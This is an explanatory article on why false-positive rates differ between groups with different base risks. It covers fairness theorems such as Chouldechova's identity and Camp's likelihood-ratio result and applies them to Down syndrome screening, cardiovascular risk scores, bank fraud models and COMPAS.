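Choosing the threshold again using local patients can restore the true-positive rate. *Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization* recommends freezing the model first, then using one group of patients to check calibration and choose the threshold, and a separate group for a single final test. Testing the threshold on the same patients used to choose it would overstate its performance.

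Choosing a threshold takes time and money. According to Codlin and colleagues, one recommendation is that tuberculosis programmes first screen without the software until they have enough cases to choose a threshold. An alternative is to start using the software and adjust the threshold until it performs as intended. Either way, a programme may have to repeat the work with each new version, and developers give little guidance on what each update changes.

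The local sample must also include affected people with low scores. Most of those in the Ho Chi Minh City study had a laboratory test only because a radiologist had already seen something suspicious on the X-ray. Codlin and colleagues therefore warn that their data can be used to compare two versions but not to choose a programme's threshold. A threshold that catches 90% of the cases found this way could catch a much smaller share of all cases in the community.

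### Fixing the false-positive rate instead

An organisation can also start from a cap on the FPR. It sorts the scores of unaffected people, sets the threshold so that only the permitted share of them reach it, and reports the resulting TPR. In the invented population, a 5% cap gives a threshold of 40%, which catches 41% of affected people.

This design suits a clinic that can follow up only a limited number of false alarms. When the event is rare, it also makes a change in the FPR quicker to detect, because unaffected people are plentiful and the sampling error is therefore small. The Neyman–Pearson formula still applies, with unaffected people as the sample and false positives in place of misses.

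Researchers often use a fixed FPR to compare two tests. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* compares a program with human readers, who on average flagged 87.5% of the breasts with cancer. At the developer's threshold the program flagged 88.7%, but a test can catch more cancers by flagging more people. At a threshold that matched the readers' FPR, the program flagged 92.1%, a difference just short of statistical significance.

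Setting thresholds by false-positive rate has the weakness that it doesn't limit the number of missed cases. When Akhtar and colleagues set their thresholds for a false-positive rate of 5% instead of a true-positive rate of 95%, the target held in eleven of the sixteen trials. But no model caught more than 45% of the tuberculosis cases, and one caught none in one set of images.

A threshold chosen to cap the FPR may miss its target when the population changes, just as one chosen for a true-positive rate may. If a hospital chose the 10% threshold because it gave an FPR of 30%, the FPR would rise to 41% once the young people left, even though the score would still be calibrated for everyone who remained.

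## Why does the false-positive rate rise with a group's base risk?

In the invented population, the common threshold of 10% gives the three age groups very different error rates.

| Age group | Base risk | FPR | TPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 3.1% | 870 ÷ 9,690 = 9.0% | 130 ÷ 310 = 41.9% | 130 ÷ 1,000 = 13% |
| Middle-aged | 5.9% | 2,550 ÷ 9,410 = 27.1% | 450 ÷ 590 = 76.3% | 450 ÷ 3,000 = 15% |
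| Old | 11.3% | 4,950 ÷ 8,870 = 55.8% | 1,050 ÷ 1,130 = 92.9% | 1,050 ÷ 6,000 = 17.5% |

An unaffected old person is six times as likely as an unaffected young person to be flagged, and is also more likely to be flagged than an affected young person. The true-positive rate and the positive predictive value also rise with age.

The score ranks old people more accurately than young people, with an AUC of 0.79 compared with 0.67.

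The false-positive rates differ because many unaffected people had a high risk. Of every 100 people with a 40% risk, 60 turn out to be unaffected, and the threshold flags all 60. The old group has many more such people.

| Age group | Unaffected, score 2% | Unaffected, score 10% | Unaffected, score 40% | All unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 8,820 | 810 | 60 | 9,690 |
| Middle-aged | 6,860 | 2,250 | 300 | 9,410 |
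| Old | 3,920 | 4,050 | 900 | 8,870 |

Most unaffected young people were at low risk, while most unaffected old people had a risk of at least 10% but did not have the event. The score cannot distinguish these old people from affected people with the same risk.

### The general formula

The same calculation works for any calibrated score. Let *f*(*r*) describe how a group's members are spread over the levels of risk *r*, let *t* be the threshold, and let *p* be the group's base risk. Of the people at risk *r*, a fraction 1 − *r* are unaffected, so

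FPR = ∫ₜ¹ (1 − *r*) *f*(*r*) d*r* ÷ (1 − *p*).

The integral adds up the unaffected people at or above the threshold, and 1 − *p* is the share of the whole group that is unaffected. The formula for the TPR is the same, with *r* in place of 1 − *r* and *p* in place of 1 − *p*.

With three score values, the integral becomes a sum. Among the old, 45% score 10% and 15% score 40%, so the FPR is (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.6) ÷ 0.887 = 0.495 ÷ 0.887, or 55.8%. For the young it is 0.087 ÷ 0.969, or 9.0%. The numerator is almost six times as large for the old, while the denominators, which are the unaffected shares of each group, differ by only 9%. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from the larger share of old people above the threshold.

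The formula also shows that a higher base risk does not always raise the FPR. Suppose 1,000 old people who score 10% develop a further illness that raises their risk to 40%. The base risk of the old group rises from 11.3% to 14.3%. But the threshold already flagged these people, and 300 more of them are now affected, so false positives fall from 4,950 to 4,650 and the FPR falls from 55.8% to 54.3%. The FPR rises when more people cross the threshold, which usually happens when base risk is higher.

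### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, links the FPR to base risk without using the distribution of scores. Take a group of *N* people, of whom *pN* are affected. A yes-or-no rule flags TPR × *pN* of them. For every true positive it also produces (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false positives, by the definition of the PPV. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* unaffected people gives

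FPR = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × TPR.

For the old group, this is (0.113 ÷ 0.887) × (0.825 ÷ 0.175) × 0.929 = 0.127 × 4.71 × 0.929, which is 55.8% again.

The identity splits the ratio of the old group's false-positive rate to the young group's into three factors. Among the old, the odds of being affected, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), are 4.0 times as high, the TPR is 2.2 times as high, and there are 30% fewer false positives per true positive. Multiplying 4.0, 2.2 and 0.7 gives a false-positive rate about 6.2 times as high among the old.

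Chouldechova's main conclusion is that if base risks differ, a rule with the same PPV in every group cannot also have both the same FPR and the same TPR in every group. If it did, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) would be the only term in the equation that differed between groups, so the equation could not hold for all of them. In the invented population, a threshold of 40% gives a PPV of 40% at every age, but the FPR is 0.6% and the TPR 13% among the young, compared with 10.1% and 53% among the old.

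The identity alone does not rule out equal error rates at the 10% threshold, because the PPV differs between groups. But a calibrated score cannot give every group the pooled rates, a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 30%. Those rates would require a PPV of 8% among the young and 25% among the old. Everyone the threshold flags has a risk of at least 10%, so the PPV in each group must also be at least 10%.

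The identity follows from the definitions, so it holds for any yes-or-no rule, even one that flags people at random. It does not prove that the FPR must be higher in the group with the higher base risk, because a lower TPR or a higher PPV could offset the higher base risk. Proving that the FPR must be higher requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed.

### When the rate must rise

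Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, proves that two conditions are enough for the false-positive rate to rise with a group's base risk. First, people with the same score must have the same chance of being affected whichever group they are in, and this chance must rise with the score. The score does not have to equal the chance, so a scale from 1 to 10 could qualify. Second, the groups must have a monotone likelihood ratio, meaning that the fraction of the higher-risk group with a given score, divided by the fraction of the lower-risk group with that score, never falls as the score rises.

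If both conditions hold and the base risks differ, the group with the higher base risk has a higher FPR, a higher TPR and a larger share of its members flagged at every threshold that flags some people but not all. Its PPV is at least as high as the other group's.

The invented population meets both conditions. The ratio of old to young is 4,000 ÷ 9,000 = 0.44 at a score of 2%, 4,500 ÷ 900 = 5 at 10%, and 1,500 ÷ 100 = 15 at 40%. The ratio also rises with the score for the other pairs of age groups. Camp uses continuous scores, but the argument is the same with three values.

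The FPR must be higher because the ratios still rise when only unaffected people are counted. At each score, the same fraction of old and young people are unaffected, so removing the affected people multiplies every ratio by the same number, 0.969 ÷ 0.887 = 1.09. The ratios become 0.49, 5.5 and 16.4.

Each group's shares add up to 100%, so a rising ratio must start below one and end above one. If the ratio is at least one at the threshold, it is at least one at every higher score, so the old group has the larger share above the threshold. If the ratio is below one at the threshold, it is below one at every lower score, so the old group has the smaller share below the threshold and therefore the larger share above it. The same reasoning applied to affected people shows that the old group's TPR is also higher.

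Camp also gives a minimum size for the gaps. At any threshold, at least one of these two statements is true, where the miss rate is one minus the TPR:

miss rate (low-risk group) ÷ miss rate (high-risk group) ≥ *p*(high) ÷ *p*(low)

FPR (high-risk group) ÷ FPR (low-risk group) ≥ (1 − *p*(low)) ÷ (1 − *p*(high))

When the old are compared with the young, the right-hand side is 3.6 in the statement about the miss rate and 1.09 in the statement about the FPR. At the 10% threshold both statements are true, because the miss rate is 8.2 times as high among the young and the FPR is 6.2 times as high among the old. At the 40% threshold only the statement about the FPR is true, because the FPR is 16 times as high among the old but the miss rate is 1.9 times as high among the young.

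If the high-risk group has at least as many false positives per member as the low-risk group, dividing its false positives per member by its smaller share of unaffected people gives the bound on the FPR. If it has fewer, the likelihood ratio must be below one at the threshold and at every lower score, so the high-risk group also has fewer missed cases per member. Dividing that number by its larger share of affected people gives the bound on the miss rate.

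For rare events, the bound on the FPR is too weak to be very useful. The largest difference it can guarantee between old and young is 9%, but the true difference is sixfold. The bound is more informative when events are common. With base risks of 20% and 50%, either the FPR is at least 1.6 times as high in the high-risk group or the miss rate is at least 2.5 times as high in the low-risk group.

Whether real scores have a monotone likelihood ratio has to be checked with data. Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, found that the condition held approximately for loan applicants, defendants awaiting trial, pedestrians stopped by the police, and law school applicants. They compared estimated risk distributions for Black and Hispanic people with those for white people, but made no comparisons by age. Their estimates are rough because they saw repayment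 only for people who had received a loan and lacked some of the information the decision makers had. In theory, the condition holds when both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, and it is most plausible when the outcome is about equally hard to predict in both groups.

### People far from the threshold

Economists call the underlying problem infra-marginality. The margin is the threshold where the decision changes, which here is a 10% risk at every age. But the FPR is an average over all unaffected people, including those whose risk is far from 10%, so it can differ between groups or change over time while the threshold stays the same.

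Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of prosecutors who begin to charge more members of one group with minor drug crimes. The new defendants are unlikely to commit violence, so judges release them before trial. The group's FPR falls because it has more unaffected members but the same number of false positives, though the policy has arguably harmed the group. Similarly, if a clinic invited another 10,000 old people who all score 2%, the old group's FPR would fall from 56% to 27%, although nobody's score or flag had changed.

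Corbett-Davies and Goel also plot the FPR at a fixed threshold for groups with different base risks and AUCs. In their model, an underlying reading follows one bell curve among unaffected people and another of equal width among affected people. The FPR rises steeply with base risk even when the AUC is the same. At an AUC of 0.80 and a 10% threshold, the model gives an FPR of 5% for a group with the base risk of the young, 14% for the middle-aged and 32% for the old. The FPR also rises with base risk in the invented population, but the gap is wider because the scores are distributed differently.

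Even a modest difference in base risk can make false-positive rates differ. In a later version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Goel and three co-authors estimate diabetes risk from age, body mass index and race in a survey of about 15,000 American adults. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans had diabetes. Among people without diabetes, a 1.5% screening threshold proposed by other researchers would flag 79% of Asian Americans and 67% of white Americans.

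The FPR is also a poor guide to how much information a score contains. At the 40% threshold, the FPR of the old group is 10.1%. If the score gave every old person the group's average risk of 11.3%, it would still be calibrated, but nobody would reach 40% and the FPR would be zero. With a 10% threshold, that score would flag every old person, and the FPR would be 100%. Corbett-Davies and Goel gradually removed information from risk scores for criminal defendants in Florida, using a threshold of 25%. The false-positive rates of Black and white defendants became equal only when the score for Black defendants was barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.57.

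The later version of the paper proves that, for almost every set of risk distributions, the threshold that is best for everyone gives different groups different false-positive rates. "Almost every" here means that equal rates would require a coincidence that a tiny change in the distributions could undo. Unlike Camp's theorem, this one does not need a monotone likelihood ratio, but it also does not determine which group has the higher rate or how large the gap is.

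### Gaps in the average score

All the results so far depend on a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, show that a similar conflict exists in the scores themselves. They consider three requirements:

- The score is calibrated in each group.
- Unaffected people have the same average score in each group.
- Affected people have the same average score in each group.

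A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base risk.

The proof takes a few lines. Let *x* be the average score of a group's unaffected members and *y* the average score of its affected members. In a calibrated score, the average over the whole group equals the base risk, so

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, or *x* = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*).

If *x* and *y* are the same in two groups with different values of *p*, the equation can hold in both only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0. That would be perfect prediction, with every affected person scoring 100% and every unaffected person scoring 0%. If affected people instead scored 25% on average at every age, unaffected people would average 2.4% among the young and 9.6% among the old.

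In the invented population, the average score is 2.9% for unaffected young people and 9.5% for unaffected old people, while it is 9.2% for affected young people and 25.4% for affected old people. Unaffected old people score slightly higher on average than affected young people.

This theorem applies to every way of computing a score, including human judgment, and to every distribution of risk. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if a score nearly meets all three requirements, either its predictions are nearly perfect or the base risks are nearly equal. The theorem rules out only meeting all three together, so under a calibrated score the groups could still have equal average scores among unaffected people and unequal averages among affected people.

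*On Fairness and Calibration* examines that option and concludes that a calibrated score can satisfy one such requirement, but that the result is no better than replacing some of an existing score's predictions at random. In the invented population, even this would fail for the old and the young. Discarding information can raise the average score of unaffected young people to at most 3.1%, their group's base risk. The average for unaffected old people is already 9.5%, and only better information could lower it. Equalising the averages of affected people also fails, because discarding information can lower the average for affected old people only to 11.3%, still above the 9.2% for affected young people.

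The impossibility theorem does not measure how large the violations must be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derive an equation that does. It covers any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, even if it is miscalibrated within groups:

*w*₀ × (gap among unaffected) + *w*₁ × (gap among affected) + miscalibration = MSE × *D*.

The gaps are differences between the two groups' average scores. Miscalibration is a weighted sum of the differences in actual risk between members of the two groups who have the same score. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between a person's score and their outcome, which is 1 if they are affected and 0 if not. *D* is the share of affected people who belong to one of the groups, minus the share of unaffected people who belong to that same group. Each of the weights *w*₀ and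 *w*₁ is larger when its category contains more people and a more even mix of the two groups.

For the old and the young, the MSE is 0.056. Old people make up 78% of the affected and 48% of the unaffected, so *D* is 0.31 and the right-hand side is 0.0173. On the left, miscalibration is zero. The gap among unaffected people is 0.066 and has a weight of 0.232, so it contributes 0.0153. The gap among affected people is 0.161 but has a weight of only 0.012, so it contributes 0.0020. The two sides match, and unaffected people account for almost nine-tenths of the total because there are so many of them.

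Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". A correction that leaves the MSE unchanged can only shift the total between miscalibration and the two gaps, while one that makes the score less accurate increases the total. In experiments on data about criminal defendants, adding more information to a model reduced the total. Standard methods for reducing one kind of gap tended to increase another, and the total rose.

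Gaps in opposite directions cancel in the total, so a small total can hide large gaps. "Unfairness" is only a label here. Elzayn and Goldin say their equation is descriptive and cannot determine which gap is ethically preferable.

In *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt prove a result that at first seems to contradict this. The closer a trained score comes to the best possible one, the more strongly it violates equal error rates. But they also show that ordinary training tends to produce calibration within groups. The accounting identity suggests how the two results fit together. As training removes miscalibration, the gaps in average scores have to account for a larger share of the total, though new information can still shrink the total.

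### When the gap need not appear

If a score predicts perfectly, every group has an FPR of zero, whatever its base risk. Two groups also have equal FPRs if their risk distributions are the same, but groups that share only the same base risk can have different FPRs. For example, if every member of a group had a risk of exactly 3.1%, the group would have the same base risk as the young, but the 10% threshold would flag none of its members.

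The gap can also vanish or reverse if the score separates people better in the higher-risk group. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people, doctors have an extra test, so 9,500 people score 2%, 500 score 40% and nobody scores 10%. The base risk is 3.9%, higher than among the young. The threshold flags 300 of the 9,610 unaffected people, so the FPR is 3.1%, about a third of the rate among the young. Camp's theorem does not apply because the likelihood ratio falls from 1.06 to zero before rising to 5.

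Redesigning a score can sometimes close the gap at one chosen threshold. Lazar and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Resolution in Algorithmic Fairness*, require the score to be calibrated but require equal error rates only for the decisions based on it. They prove that this is possible if both groups can reach the same pair of error rates and, at those rates, each group's PPV is at or above the threshold and the share of its unflagged people who are affected is below it.

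The invented population passes this test for the young and the old. The young keep their scores, so their FPR stays at 9.0% and their TPR at 41.9%. The old get new scores, 37% for about 1,270 people and 7.5% for the other 8,730. If people are assigned so that 37% of the smaller set and 7.5% of the larger set are positives, both scores are calibrated. The common threshold of 10% flags only the smaller set, so the old have the same error rates as the young.

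To achieve this, the designer has to hide information. About 340 old people with a known risk of 40% would get a score of 7.5%, and the number of missed cases among the old would rise from 80 to 656. Other designs would do little better, because with the information available, no calibrated score with equal error rates for the two groups at this threshold can catch more than 44% of affected people. Lazar and Vijaykumar note that better data makes equal rates easier to reach, because it improves the score's performance in each group.

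The gap can disappear if the threshold applies to a raw test reading instead of a risk. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's model, the reading can follow the same two bell curves at every age, one for people with the condition and one for people without it. A single cut-off on the reading then gives every age group the same FPR and TPR. The gap appears once the score combines the reading with age to estimate risk, because an old person needs a lower reading than a young person to reach a 10% risk.

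But a single cut-off on the reading corresponds to a different risk at each age. With an AUC of 0.80, a cut-off that corresponds to a 10% risk for the middle-aged gives every group an FPR of 14%. A young person at that cut-off has a 5% risk, and an old person has an 18% risk. A doctor who used it would flag young people with a 5% risk and send home old people with a 17% risk.

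## How large are the gaps in practice?

In the invented population, the common threshold flags unaffected old people at six times the rate of unaffected young people. In studies of pregnancy screening, bank fraud and reoffending, the higher-risk group's false-positive rate is usually two to three times the lower-risk group's. The gap is much wider in screening for heart disease and stroke, where age is by far the strongest predictor.

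### Down syndrome

The chance that a fetus has Down syndrome rises with the mother's age. The first-trimester combined test estimates this chance from her age, an ultrasound measurement of the fluid at the back of the fetus's neck, and the levels of two substances in her blood. Engels, Heijboer and colleagues (2011), in *Performance of first‐trimester combined test for Down syndrome*, analysed 26,274 pregnancies at a fetal medicine centre. They compared women under 36 with women of 36 and over, using the same threshold of 1 in 200 (0.5%) for both groups.

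| Mother's age | Share of pregnancies | Share of Down syndrome cases | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 36 | 70.6% | 43% | 94.5% | 4.1% |
| 36 and over | 29.4% | 57% | 95.8% | 13.0% |

The shares of pregnancies and cases imply that base risk was about 3.2 times as high in the older group. The false-positive rate was also 3.2 times as high, which follows from Chouldechova's identity because the two groups had almost the same TPR and a similar PPV. In the invented population, where the score is much weaker, the young also have far more missed cases.

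Engels and colleagues report that the odds of an affected pregnancy after a positive result fell as the mother's age rose. This is harder to explain, because under Camp's two conditions a higher-risk group can't have a lower PPV than a lower-risk group. The test may have overestimated the risk of the oldest women, or the risk distributions may have lacked a monotone likelihood ratio. The pattern could also be due to chance, since Down syndrome is rare and the PPV at each age depends on few cases.

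With the combined test, the false-positive rate (FPR) was 13% for the older women and 4.1% for the younger women. A rule based on age alone, offering a diagnostic test to every woman of 36 and over, would raise the older women's FPR to 100%. In these data, that rule would cover 57% of Down syndrome cases with an overall FPR of about 29%, while the combined test caught about 95% with an overall FPR of under 7%. Engels and colleagues therefore advise against offering diagnostic tests by age, though they suggest a stricter threshold of 1 in 100 for the older group.

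Many screening programmes have since adopted blood tests for fetal DNA, either in place of the combined test or as a second test for women it flags. The 2011 figures therefore describe an older form of screening.

### Heart disease and stroke

In *Screening for Future Cardiovascular Disease Using Age Alone*, Wald, Simmonds and Morris (2011) asked how much a screening programme would lose by considering only age. They simulated 500,000 people aged 0 to 89 with the age and sex distribution of England and Wales, and used a national health survey to set rates of smoking and diabetes and levels of blood pressure and cholesterol. They then used the Framingham equations, which combine these factors with age and sex, to calculate each person's risk of a first heart attack or stroke in each of the next ten years, and used a random draw to decide whether the person had one.

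The simulation generated events from the same equations as the risk score. The score was therefore calibrated by design, so miscalibration cannot explain any difference between ages.

Wald and colleagues compared two methods at equal detection rates. One flagged everyone above a certain age. The other calculated each person's ten-year risk every five years from age 40 and flagged them once that risk reached a threshold.

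| TPR | Age threshold | FPR, age alone | Risk threshold | FPR, risk equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 66 years | 12% | 20% | 9% |
| 86% | 55 years | 24% | 8% | 21% |
| 91% | 50 years | 31% | 5% | 27% |

To catch 86% of events, the risk equation wrongly flagged 21% of unaffected people, only slightly fewer than the 24% flagged using age alone. Wald and colleagues argue that programmes should consider using age alone, because it is simpler and needs no blood test. They estimate that using age alone would cost about £2,000 per year of healthy life gained, compared with about £2,200 for the risk equation.

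Screening by age alone creates the largest possible gap between age groups. With a threshold of 55 years, the FPR and TPR are both 0% for everyone younger and both 100% for everyone older. A healthy 70-year-old is flagged even with low blood pressure and low cholesterol.

The risk equation comes close to this extreme. At a TPR of 86%, age alone flagged every unaffected person aged 55 or over, who made up 24 of every 100 unaffected people. At the same TPR, the equation flagged about 18 of those 24, an FPR of 75%, and about four of the 76 younger people, an FPR of 5%. These figures are rough because the published percentages are rounded, but they imply that the FPR was about 14 times as high in the older group.

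Younger people are instead more likely to have their events missed. With a 20% threshold, the equation missed 5% of people over 70 who had an event but 52% of those in their fifties. An event at 50 also takes away more years of healthy life than one at 70, but a target TPR counts them equally. At a TPR of 86%, the people flagged accounted for only 72% of the healthy years lost, and at a TPR of 66%, they accounted for only 45%.

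The FPR also depends on who is included in the population. In the simulation, people under 40 made up about half of the unaffected people, and few people under 40 had an event or were flagged. When Wald and colleagues left this age group out, the false-positive rates roughly doubled at the same detection rates, so the 24% for age alone became about 48%, even though the same people aged 40 or over were flagged. The AUC for age alone fell from 0.89 to 0.79, because it no longer included easy comparisons such as ranking a child below a pensioner.

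Leaving out people under 40 narrows the gap between ages too. The equation still wrongly flags four younger people, but out of about 26 who are unaffected instead of 76. The younger group's FPR therefore rises from 5% to about 15%, while the older group's stays at 75%, so the gap shrinks from fourteenfold to fivefold. The narrower age range gives the more useful comparison, because no programme would screen children for heart disease.

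In practice the gap could be narrower still. The Framingham equations overestimate risk in people under about 65 relative to older people, which puts more younger people over a fixed risk threshold and raises their FPR. The overestimate has little effect on how the equations rank people, and Wald and colleagues obtained almost the same curve for age alone from recorded events in England and Wales.

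### Bank account fraud

Banks score applications for new accounts to find fraudsters who use a stolen or invented identity. A false positive is an honest applicant whom the bank refuses. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Bank Account Fraud datasets so that researchers could study this problem without access to customers' records. Each of the six datasets contains a million artificial applications, generated by a model trained on real applications to a large bank.

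Jesus and colleagues set the threshold to give an overall false-positive rate of 5%, because banks do not want to lose too many honest customers, and measured how much fraud a model could catch. They divided applicants into those over 50 and those 50 or under. In the main dataset, the older group made up 23% of applicants and had a fraud rate of 1.8%, compared with 0.9% in the younger group.

The researchers trained 100 versions of LightGBM, a widely used program that combines many decision trees. In the versions that caught the most fraud, the younger group's false-positive rate was about 0.3 times the older group's. At an overall false-positive rate of 5%, that means about 11% for older applicants and 3% for younger ones.

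The gap appears in real data as well as artificial data. *FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022) used more than 500,000 real applications with the same 5% limit. The ordinary LightGBM model caught the most fraud when the ratio between the age groups' false-positive rates was about 0.33.

According to Jesus and colleagues, the older group may have more fraud because banks give older customers more credit, which makes them attractive to impersonate. If so, honest older applicants are being refused accounts because of crimes committed by people who only pretend to be their age.

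The difference in fraud rates may not explain the whole gap. The odds of fraud were twice as high in the older group, but its FPR was more than three times as high. Chouldechova's identity implies that the models caught a larger share of the fraud among older applicants, produced more false positives per true positive among them, or both. Jesus and colleagues do not give the TPR by age, which would help distinguish these possibilities.

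A controlled experiment shows why the TPR matters. In *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022), Pombal, Cruz and colleagues assigned each applicant in a set of real applications to an invented group, A or B. They then trained several kinds of model and set the overall FPR at 5%.

- When fraud was two or four times as common in group A, that group had a higher FPR and a lower miss rate.
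- When fraud was equally common in both groups but harder to detect in group A, that group had a higher FPR and a higher miss rate.

In the first version, hiding the group from the model balanced the error rates because nothing else in the application revealed the group. The score would then have understated the risk in group A and overstated it in group B. Hiding an applicant's age would probably have less effect, since a model can partly infer age from details such as employment status.

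A larger difference in base risk does not always widen the gap. In another of the Bank Account Fraud datasets, the two age groups are the same size and fraud is almost five times as common among older applicants (1.9% compared with 0.4%). The ratio between the groups' false-positive rates was still about the same as in the main dataset, which surprised Jesus and colleagues. This may be because the honest applications in each group, which alone determine the FPR, still came from the same source, even though the researchers changed how many fraudulent and honest applications they drew from each group.

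The more recent *Fair for a few* (Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger differences on the main dataset. It finds fraud in 3.5% of older applicants and 1.0% of younger ones. Its older group contains only 4% of applicants instead of 23%, so it seems to start at a higher age. Three standard models flagged older applicants at 16, 46 and 53 times the rate of younger ones.

These ratios include correct flags, so they are not ratios of false-positive rates. The models with ratios of 46 and 53 also caught almost no fraud, which makes them irrelevant to a bank that wants to catch most of it. The model with a ratio of 16 is more informative because it caught 34% of fraud. Only 5% of its flags were correct, so the ratio of its false-positive rates must have been about 15. But it was a naive Bayes model, which treats every detail in an application as independent evidence. Such models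 tend to exaggerate the risk of people with several related warning signs, which may account for part of the gap.

The choice of model affects the size of the gap. Cruz and colleagues trained a version of LightGBM with a penalty for unequal false-positive rates. On new applications, it caught 66% of fraud, and the ratio of false-positive rates between the age groups was 0.88. Ordinary LightGBM models, chosen by the same mix of fairness and performance, caught 61% with a ratio of 0.67. A competing method almost equalised the rates, with a ratio of 0.98, but caught only 24% of fraud.

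*Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) also uses these data with age as the sensitive trait, but its goal is a model that makes the same prediction for two applicants who differ only in age. Such a model could still refuse honest older applicants more often than honest younger ones, because other details in their applications differ.

### Reoffending

COMPAS is a commercial score from 1 to 10 that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published data on 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, including who reoffended within two years. It counted defendants as flagged if they scored 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants because their false-positive rate was almost twice that of white defendants.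 Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the PPV was about the same for both groups.

Reoffending becomes less common with age, so young defendants should have a higher false-positive rate than older ones. Downey (2018) reanalysed ProPublica's data and calculated the rates by age as well as race. The age figures cover the 6,150 Black and white defendants.

| Group | Base risk | TPR | Miss rate | FPR | PPV |
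|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 51.4% | 72.0% | 28.0% | 44.8% | 63.0% |
| White | 39.4% | 52.3% | 47.7% | 23.5% | 59.1% |
| Under 25 | 57.4% | 75.9% | 24.1% | 55.9% | 64.7% |
| 25 to 45 | 47.8% | 65.8% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 61.9% |
| Over 45 | 32.9% | 45.6% | 54.4% | 18.3% | 54.9% |

The gap between the youngest and oldest defendants is wider than the gap between Black and white defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged 56% of those under 25 and 18% of those over 45.

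Part of the racial gap in FPR comes from age. About 25% of the Black defendants were under 25, compared with 16% of the white defendants. If the white defendants who did not reoffend had had the same ages as their Black counterparts, and the white FPR at each age had stayed the same, their overall FPR would have been about 28% instead of 23.5%, which would remove about a fifth of the gap. Within each age group, Black defendants still have a higher FPR and a higher base risk. Among those over 45, for example, the FPR is 32% for Black defendants and 10% for white defendants, with base risks of 40% and 28%.

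Camp checked whether the two conditions of his theorem hold for race in these data. The score is approximately calibrated, since Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. The likelihood ratio, which is the share of Black defendants with a given score divided by the share of white defendants with that score, also rises with the score. In Downey's counts, it is 0.39 at a score of 1, almost exactly 1 at a score of 5, and 3.0 at a score of 10.

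Camp's theorem therefore applies. Because the ratio is about one at the threshold, both gaps should be at least as large as the theorem's minimums. The FPR is 1.9 times as high for Black defendants, above the minimum of 1.25, and the miss rate is 1.7 times as high for white defendants, above the minimum of 1.31.

The same check gives a less consistent result for age. Downey finds COMPAS about equally well calibrated in all three age groups. But the ratio of the under-25s' share to the over-45s' share, calculated from his counts, rises to 2.5 at a score of 4, falls to 1.8 at 6, then rises to 8 at 10. The monotone likelihood ratio condition therefore fails, although the dip could be chance. The theorem's conclusion still holds at ProPublica's threshold, because the ratio is above one at every score from 5 up. With equal calibration, that is enough for under-25s to have a higher FPR than over-45s.

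The gaps are smaller than some simple calculations predict. Downey calculated what the false-positive rates would be if flagged people reoffended at the same rate in every group, and unflagged people also had a single reoffending rate across groups. The false-positive rate would then be 79% among defendants under 25 and 3% among those over 45. The actual gap is narrower because young defendants reoffended more often than older ones, both among those flagged and among those not flagged.

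Equal false-positive rates can also hide the fact that a score overstates one group's risk relative to another's. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged 35.6% of women and 35.0% of men, although women had a much lower base risk (37% compared with 49%). Downey found that women reoffended less often than men at every score, with women scoring one or two points higher than men with the same risk. These higher scores raised women's FPR to the men's level.

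All these figures depend on the measure of reoffending. A new arrest is an imperfect sign of a new crime, and the police may arrest some groups more readily than others for the same behaviour. Pombal and colleagues tested the effect of a similar error on fraud models by labelling honest applicants from one group as fraudsters in the training data until fraud seemed twice as common in that group. The models then had a wider gap in false-positive rates than when fraud really was twice as common. Unequal policing could therefore account for part of the COMPAS gap, but we cannot tell how much from these data.

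### The four cases compared

Chouldechova's identity uses the odds of being affected, so the table compares the groups' odds with their false-positive rates. In each pair, the lower-risk group comes first. The two ratios tend to rise together, but neither reliably predicts the other. For example, the odds differ less in the fraud data than in the Down syndrome data, yet the gap in false-positive rates is about the same. Figures marked "about" are calculated from published results.

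| Case | Fixed in advance | Groups | Ratio of odds | TPR | FPR | Ratio of FPRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down syndrome, combined test | Risk of 1 in 200 | Under 36; 36 and over | About 3.2 | 94.5%; 95.8% | 4.1%; 13.0% | 3.2 |
| Heart disease and stroke, age alone | Overall TPR of 86% | Under 55; 55 and over | About 19 | 0%; 100% | 0%; 100% | Infinite |
| Heart disease and stroke, risk equation | Overall TPR of 86% | Under 55; 55 and over | About 19 | Not reported | About 5%; about 75% | About 14 |
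| Bank account fraud | Overall FPR of 5% | 50 and under; over 50 | About 2.0 | Not reported | About 3%; about 11% | About 3.3 |
| COMPAS, by race | Score of 5 | White; Black | About 1.6 | 52.3%; 72.0% | 23.5%; 44.8% | 1.9 |
| COMPAS, by age | Score of 5 | Over 45; under 25 | About 2.7 | 45.6%; 75.9% | 18.3%; 55.9% | 3.1 |

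## How can a gap caused by base risk be told from a faulty test?

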